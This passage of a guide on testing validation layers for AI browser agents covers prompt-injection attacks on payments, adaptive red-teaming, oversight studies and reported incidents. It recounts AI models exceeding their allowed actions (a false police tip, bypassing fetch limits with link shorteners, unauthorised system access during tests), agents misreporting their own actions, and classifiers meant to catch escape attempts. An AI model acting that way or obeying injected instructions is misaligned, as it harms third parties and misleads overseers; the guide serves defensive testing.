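On average, people avoided 72% of the 16 tricks when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows better results in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could account for the smaller differences.

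The results look different if we separate the tricks that Operator avoided alone from those where it had paused to ask:

| | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 tricks Operator avoided alone | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 tricks where Operator paused to ask | 33% | 54% |

These averages come from the published rates for each trick. On the first 11 tricks, the agent had already made a good choice, and people mostly had to let it continue. On the other five, people had to decide for themselves, and they still fell for the trick almost half the time. Asking people was better than leaving them to do the task alone, but often they couldn't see the trick either. A prompt that named the trick ("This box shares your data with advertisers, and you don't need it to subscribe") might have helped more, though the researchers didn't test one.

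Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the alternatives. Eight said they kept switching between the agent's written plan and the page, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

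People often avoided a trick by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they hadn't identified the trick, but it left the task unfinished. They nearly always looked closely when the agent explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order, but with only eight tasks each, they had little time to develop approval fatigue.

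The results suggest that a layer shouldn't rely on watch mode alone, although a recording is easier to ignore than an agent spending one's own money, and Operator is now an old system. Watch mode can detect whether the user has the page open, but not whether they have noticed the pre-ticked box. The layer should require watching only for short, sensitive stretches of a task, and still show a card before the committing action.

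### Ways to ask less

The table compares four ways to reduce the number of prompts, using the lunch payment as an example.

| Method | Rule in Sam's case | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | The user approves "find the bill, then pay Sam Patel his share" once, at the start | A check on details that the agent learns later |
| Review everything at the end | The agent prepares the payment and a message to Sam, and the user approves both together | Any use for actions that must take effect during the task |
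| Standing permission with limits | "Pay Sam Patel up to $20 at a time and $40 a week until the end of the month" | A check on each payment within the limits |
| Prompts scaled to risk | Small payments to known payees go through, and others need a card | A check on anything the layer wrongly rates as low-risk |

**Approving a plan** works best when the plan includes the important details, such as the payee and amount. An agent asked to pay a bill can't include the amount until it has found the bill. If the user approves the plan without it, a false amount on the page can become part of the approved task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, although the agent may depart from it. The layer should therefore treat the plan as permission only for the sites, payees and amounts it names, and ask again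 about any details that were missing or have changed.

**A single review at the end** requires a way to hold changes back until then. In YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, the agent works on what look like the real files, but its changes take effect only when the user accepts them. The user must also approve before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and needed the user less. In another 11 tasks, a command had a hidden harmful side effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in eight of these, and in the other three the changes remained on hold for the user to reject.

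A web agent can use drafts and shopping carts in the same way, but most websites have no general way to hold changes back. The user may also accept a final list of forty changes as carelessly as forty separate prompts. The layer can group the routine changes and show each payment, message and deletion separately.

**Standing permissions** save the most prompts when the same action comes up often. But each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, according to Wang and colleagues, who found no product with a systematic way to narrow it again. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a help page for its coding agent Codex, advises people to choose "Always allow" only for apps they trust the agent to use automatically, and to stay present for payment and account steps.

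The limits on a standing permission determine how much an attacker can gain. If the user allows any payment under $20, a stranger's comment can lead the agent to send $19 repeatedly. If the permission names Sam Patel's account and sets a weekly total of $40, the worst result is that Sam wrongly receives $40 a week, and Sam may well return it. A standing permission should therefore fix the payee as well as the amount, and it should expire. Once a week, the layer can list the payments made under the permission. This summary replaces several prompts, but the user learns of a mistake only after the money has gone.

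**Scaling prompts to risk** directs the user's attention to actions where a mistake would do the most harm. The layer can let a search proceed, show an ordinary card for a $15 payment to a known payee, and require a second device for a large transfer to a new one. Better risk classes may not reduce the number of prompts much by themselves, as Waghmare and Sufi found, because so many of an agent's actions are hard to undo. The number falls when the layer stops asking about the minor ones, such as a $3 payment to someone the user pays every week.

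An attacker can avoid a prompt by keeping payments below such a threshold, as may have happened in the $3 licence-key scam. The layer can reduce this risk by always asking about a new payee, whatever the amount, and by keeping a running total of payments made without a prompt. If the user limits that total to $20, the layer asks for confirmation at the seventh $3 payment.

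## Testing the checks

To test a validation layer, testers have to create the bad cases on purpose, repeat them and check where the money went. A few correct payments to Sam don't show that the layer works, because an agent with no checks would usually pay Sam correctly too.

### Defining the forbidden effects

The tester starts by listing what must not happen, in terms of changes that a server can record. For the payment to Sam, the forbidden effects might be:

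- any payment other than a single one of $15 to Sam Patel's account
- any change to the user's password, contacts or access settings
- any transfer of data from the payment site to another site

An effect counts even if the agent later reverses it. TRACE, the test procedure for misheard commands, also counts a wrong order that the agent later replaces.

The tester also has to decide what the attacker can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and sorts attackers by their access. An external attacker can change only what the agent may read, a user-level attacker can add text to the user's input, and an internal attacker can alter the model or its memory. The stranger who comments under Sam's payment is external. Such an attacker can do the same damage with false data, like a wrong account number, as with instructions. A test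 that contains only hidden instructions would miss attacks that use false data.

### Building matched versions of each task

Each altered version of a task should differ from the ordinary one in only one way, so the tester can tell what caused a different result.

| Version | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; the comment under the old payment says "Thanks for lunch!" | $15 goes to Sam Patel |
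| Hostile instruction | The comment tells AI agents to pay another account | $15 goes to Sam Patel and nothing to the other account |
| Authorised payment | The hostile comment stays, but the user has asked to pay that account | The payment goes through |
| False data | A stranger's profile also uses the name "Sam Patel" | The money goes to the account in the user's contacts, or the agent asks |
| Missing amount | Noise covers the word "fifteen" | The agent asks for the amount |
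| Nothing to pay | The user asks only for a list of past payments, on a page with a payment form | No payment |

The authorised payment shows whether a layer blocks anything a suspicious comment mentions. The test includes a last version with no attacker because agents sometimes submit forms that nobody asked them to.

### Recording what the server received

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did, since some agents misreported their actions in tests by Hossen and by Liu and colleagues. The tester should instead read the server's log and compare the server's database before and after each run.

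The record should count attempts and effects separately. Suppose the agent tries to pay the stranger in 40 of 100 runs and the layer stops 39 of the payments. With a stronger model, the agent might try in only one of the 100 runs and succeed. The attack success rate is 1% in both cases, but in the second the layer stopped nothing. Running the same tasks with the layer switched off also shows the difference.

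Checking only for one particular harmful call isn't enough, because an agent that reached the same result by another route would pass. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, who built BrowseSafe, criticise earlier benchmarks for often testing this way.

The tester has to decide who answers the confirmation cards. If a simulated user approves every card, the test shows what the automatic checks stop on their own. If the simulated user refuses every flagged action, the test shows the best possible case, and the Verifiable Action Card's 0% attack rate came from a test of this kind. To learn how many bad actions people would approve, the tester has to show the cards to real people, mixed in with many harmless ones.

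### Repeating the runs

The same model can treat the same page differently from one run to the next. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five independent runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

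A clean result therefore means little without the number of runs behind it. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Runs without a success | The true rate could still be as high as |
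|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

The access-approval gate stopped every forbidden change in 70 attack runs, so by this calculation its failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. But the gate is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request, so a reviewer can learn more by reading the code than by repeating the runs. This upper limit matters more for a critic or a detector, whose verdict on the same input can vary. In either case, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and 70 runs of one comment provide very little evidence about how a check would handle a differently worded comment.

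The tester should restore the site, the account balance and the agent's memory before every run. Otherwise a payment from one run can change what the agent does in the next.

### Letting the attacker adapt

A layer that passes a fixed set of attacks may fail as soon as someone rewrites them, as the SnapGuard detector did when the pop-ups changed. The tester can build the rewriting into the procedure:

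1. Run the fixed attacks and record the results.
2. Tell the attacker, who may be a person or a model, whether each attempt worked and which check stopped it if it didn't.
3. Let the attacker rewrite the attack up to a set limit, such as 100 attempts per task.
4. Report the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
5. Rerun each winning attack on fresh copies of the site. An attack that worked once in 100 attempts may have been lucky, while another may work nearly every time.

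Some of the attackers should be people. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. The tester should also hide some tasks from the layer's developers, who might otherwise tune the layer to the test.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Hostile runs in which a forbidden effect occurred, divided by all hostile runs |
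| Task completion | Runs in which the requested effect occurred and no forbidden one did, divided by all runs |
| False blocks | Legitimate actions that the layer stopped, divided by all legitimate actions the agent attempted |
| Prompts per task | Questions and confirmations shown to the user, divided by the number of tasks |
| Wrong actions later corrected | Runs in which the agent or user reversed a forbidden effect, divided by all runs |

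The tester should report task completion separately for ordinary and hostile runs. A layer that stops the task whenever it detects an attack is safe, but it lets anyone who can post a comment prevent the user from paying Sam.

A layer can do well on one measure by doing badly on another. In the invented figures below, each layer has 100 ordinary runs and 100 hostile runs, and the simulated user always answers prompts correctly.

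| Layer | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | False blocks | Prompts per ordinary task | Wrong payments later corrected, in hostile runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every payment | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Asks before each of the six steps | 0% | 95% | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Pays at once and tries to reverse mistakes | 20% | 95% | 0% | 0 | 18% |
| Compares the payee and amount, then shows one card | 1% | 92% | 3% | 1 | 0% |

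The layer that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. The layer that asks the user six times looks excellent because the simulated user never tires. The third layer would appear to have an attack success rate of only 2% if the tester looked at the final balances, because it got the money back in 18 of its 20 failures. It might not have been able to get the money back from a real recipient.

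A weak agent can also make a layer look more effective than it is. If the agent gets lost before it reaches the hostile comment, the run counts as a failed attack even though no check blocked anything. The tester should therefore also calculate the attack success rate for only the runs in which the agent read the hostile content.

### When two checks fail together

Suppose a detector and a critic each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is:

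**P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(critic misses, given that the detector missed)**

If the errors are independent, the critic still misses 10% of the attacks that get past the detector, and 10 of every 1,000 attacks get through. If the critic misses every attack that the detector misses, 100 get through, as many as with the detector alone. If it misses half of them, 50 get through.

Both checks are likely to make the same error when they run on the same model, read the same misleading label or compare the payment with the same misheard amount. An attacker who can adapt will also look for wording that gets past both. Checks that use different evidence, such as a detector that reads the page and code that compares account numbers, are less likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues argue that defending single components is not enough for agents, but a second check helps only by catching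 errors that the first one misses.

The tester can measure this directly by running every check on every attack, even after one check has blocked it, and counting the attacks that all the checks miss.

### What developers report

Developers' published attack rates come from very different tests. The table gives results for two Claude models. Anthropic published the first row when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension. VentureBeat took the other rows from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

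| Model and setting | Attack success | Attacker's attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in the browser extension | About 1% of attacks | 100 per test environment, adaptive | On |
| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | 17.8% | 1 | Off |
| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | 78.6% | 200 | Off |
| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | 57.1% | 200 | On |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 0% | 200 | Off |

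Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

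OpenAI and Google provide less comparable data. OpenAI's 92% figure for Operator measures confirmations, not attacks, and Parker gives no error rates for Chrome's checks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The 1% for Opus 4.5 is the share of attacks that succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so if it used them all, an average of one attack succeeded per environment. Those successes could have been concentrated in a few environments or spread across most of them. The 0% for Opus 5 is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which no developer's test set is, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

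A buyer also cannot calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's overall success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Reaching that rate took up to 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

Many of the tests are also private. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues complain that outsiders can't reproduce the results in developers' system cards or use them to track progress. Comparisons within one test are more useful. For example, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% shows improvement because both models were given the same test and the same number of attempts.

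The buyer's product may not match the tested one either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's two newest models are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. So a buyer can't tell from a model's name alone which safeguards were on.

### Why tests belong on copies of sites

A good test leads agents to attempt harmful actions, and on a live site any attempt that succeeds can harm someone, even when the test contains no attack.

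On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but "did not rule out form submissions."

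More than ten weeks passed before anyone noticed the false tip. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had investigated it, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

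The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. The report sorts Claude's actions into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages a tool could fetch

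Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

The word "destructive" made the outcome depend on which forms the model classified as harmless. A validation layer could have prevented the false tip with a simple rule that held every form submission as a committing action, however the model classified it. The shortened links, like LayerX's game, require a check on the address where the browser ends up.

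Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also notified the agencies involved and is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, adds that specifying targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

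Anthropic had already added one such classifier after earlier incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This might not stop a false tip, because the model was supposed to be on the police page.

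Testers also have to verify that a copy is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million.

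Searching logs afterwards can't undo what an agent has sent, so the network has to block outside connections by default, except the one the agent needs to reach its model. Before each batch of runs, a small program inside the test network should try to contact an outside address, and the runs should start only if that attempt fails. The UK institute is adding network controls and monitoring meant to block harmful actions as they happen, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

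The tester can also reset copies, read their server logs and plant a hostile comment without exposing anyone else's agent to it. However, copies leave out much of what makes real sites difficult, such as adverts that change and card forms from other companies. Once a layer has passed its tests on copies, the tester can try ordinary tasks on live sites while code holds back every request that might change something. The tester can then find navigation problems and needless warnings without paying anyone.

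### Acceptance checklist

A buyer or reviewer should ask the supplier for:

- [ ] a list of forbidden effects, written before the test, that a server can record
- [ ] results for ordinary and hostile versions of the same tasks, including risky actions that the user did request
- [ ] server records of both attempts and effects, with the layer on and off
- [ ] all five measures from the same runs, with the same settings
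- [ ] the number of runs behind every 0%, and the highest rate those runs leave possible
- [ ] attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts by an attacker who sees how the layer responds
- [ ] the share of attacks that every check missed, counted directly
- [ ] a test of the confirmation cards with real people, most of whose requests were harmless
- [ ] proof that the test network blocked outside connections
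- [ ] results for the model and safeguards that the buyer will use, and a new test whenever either changes
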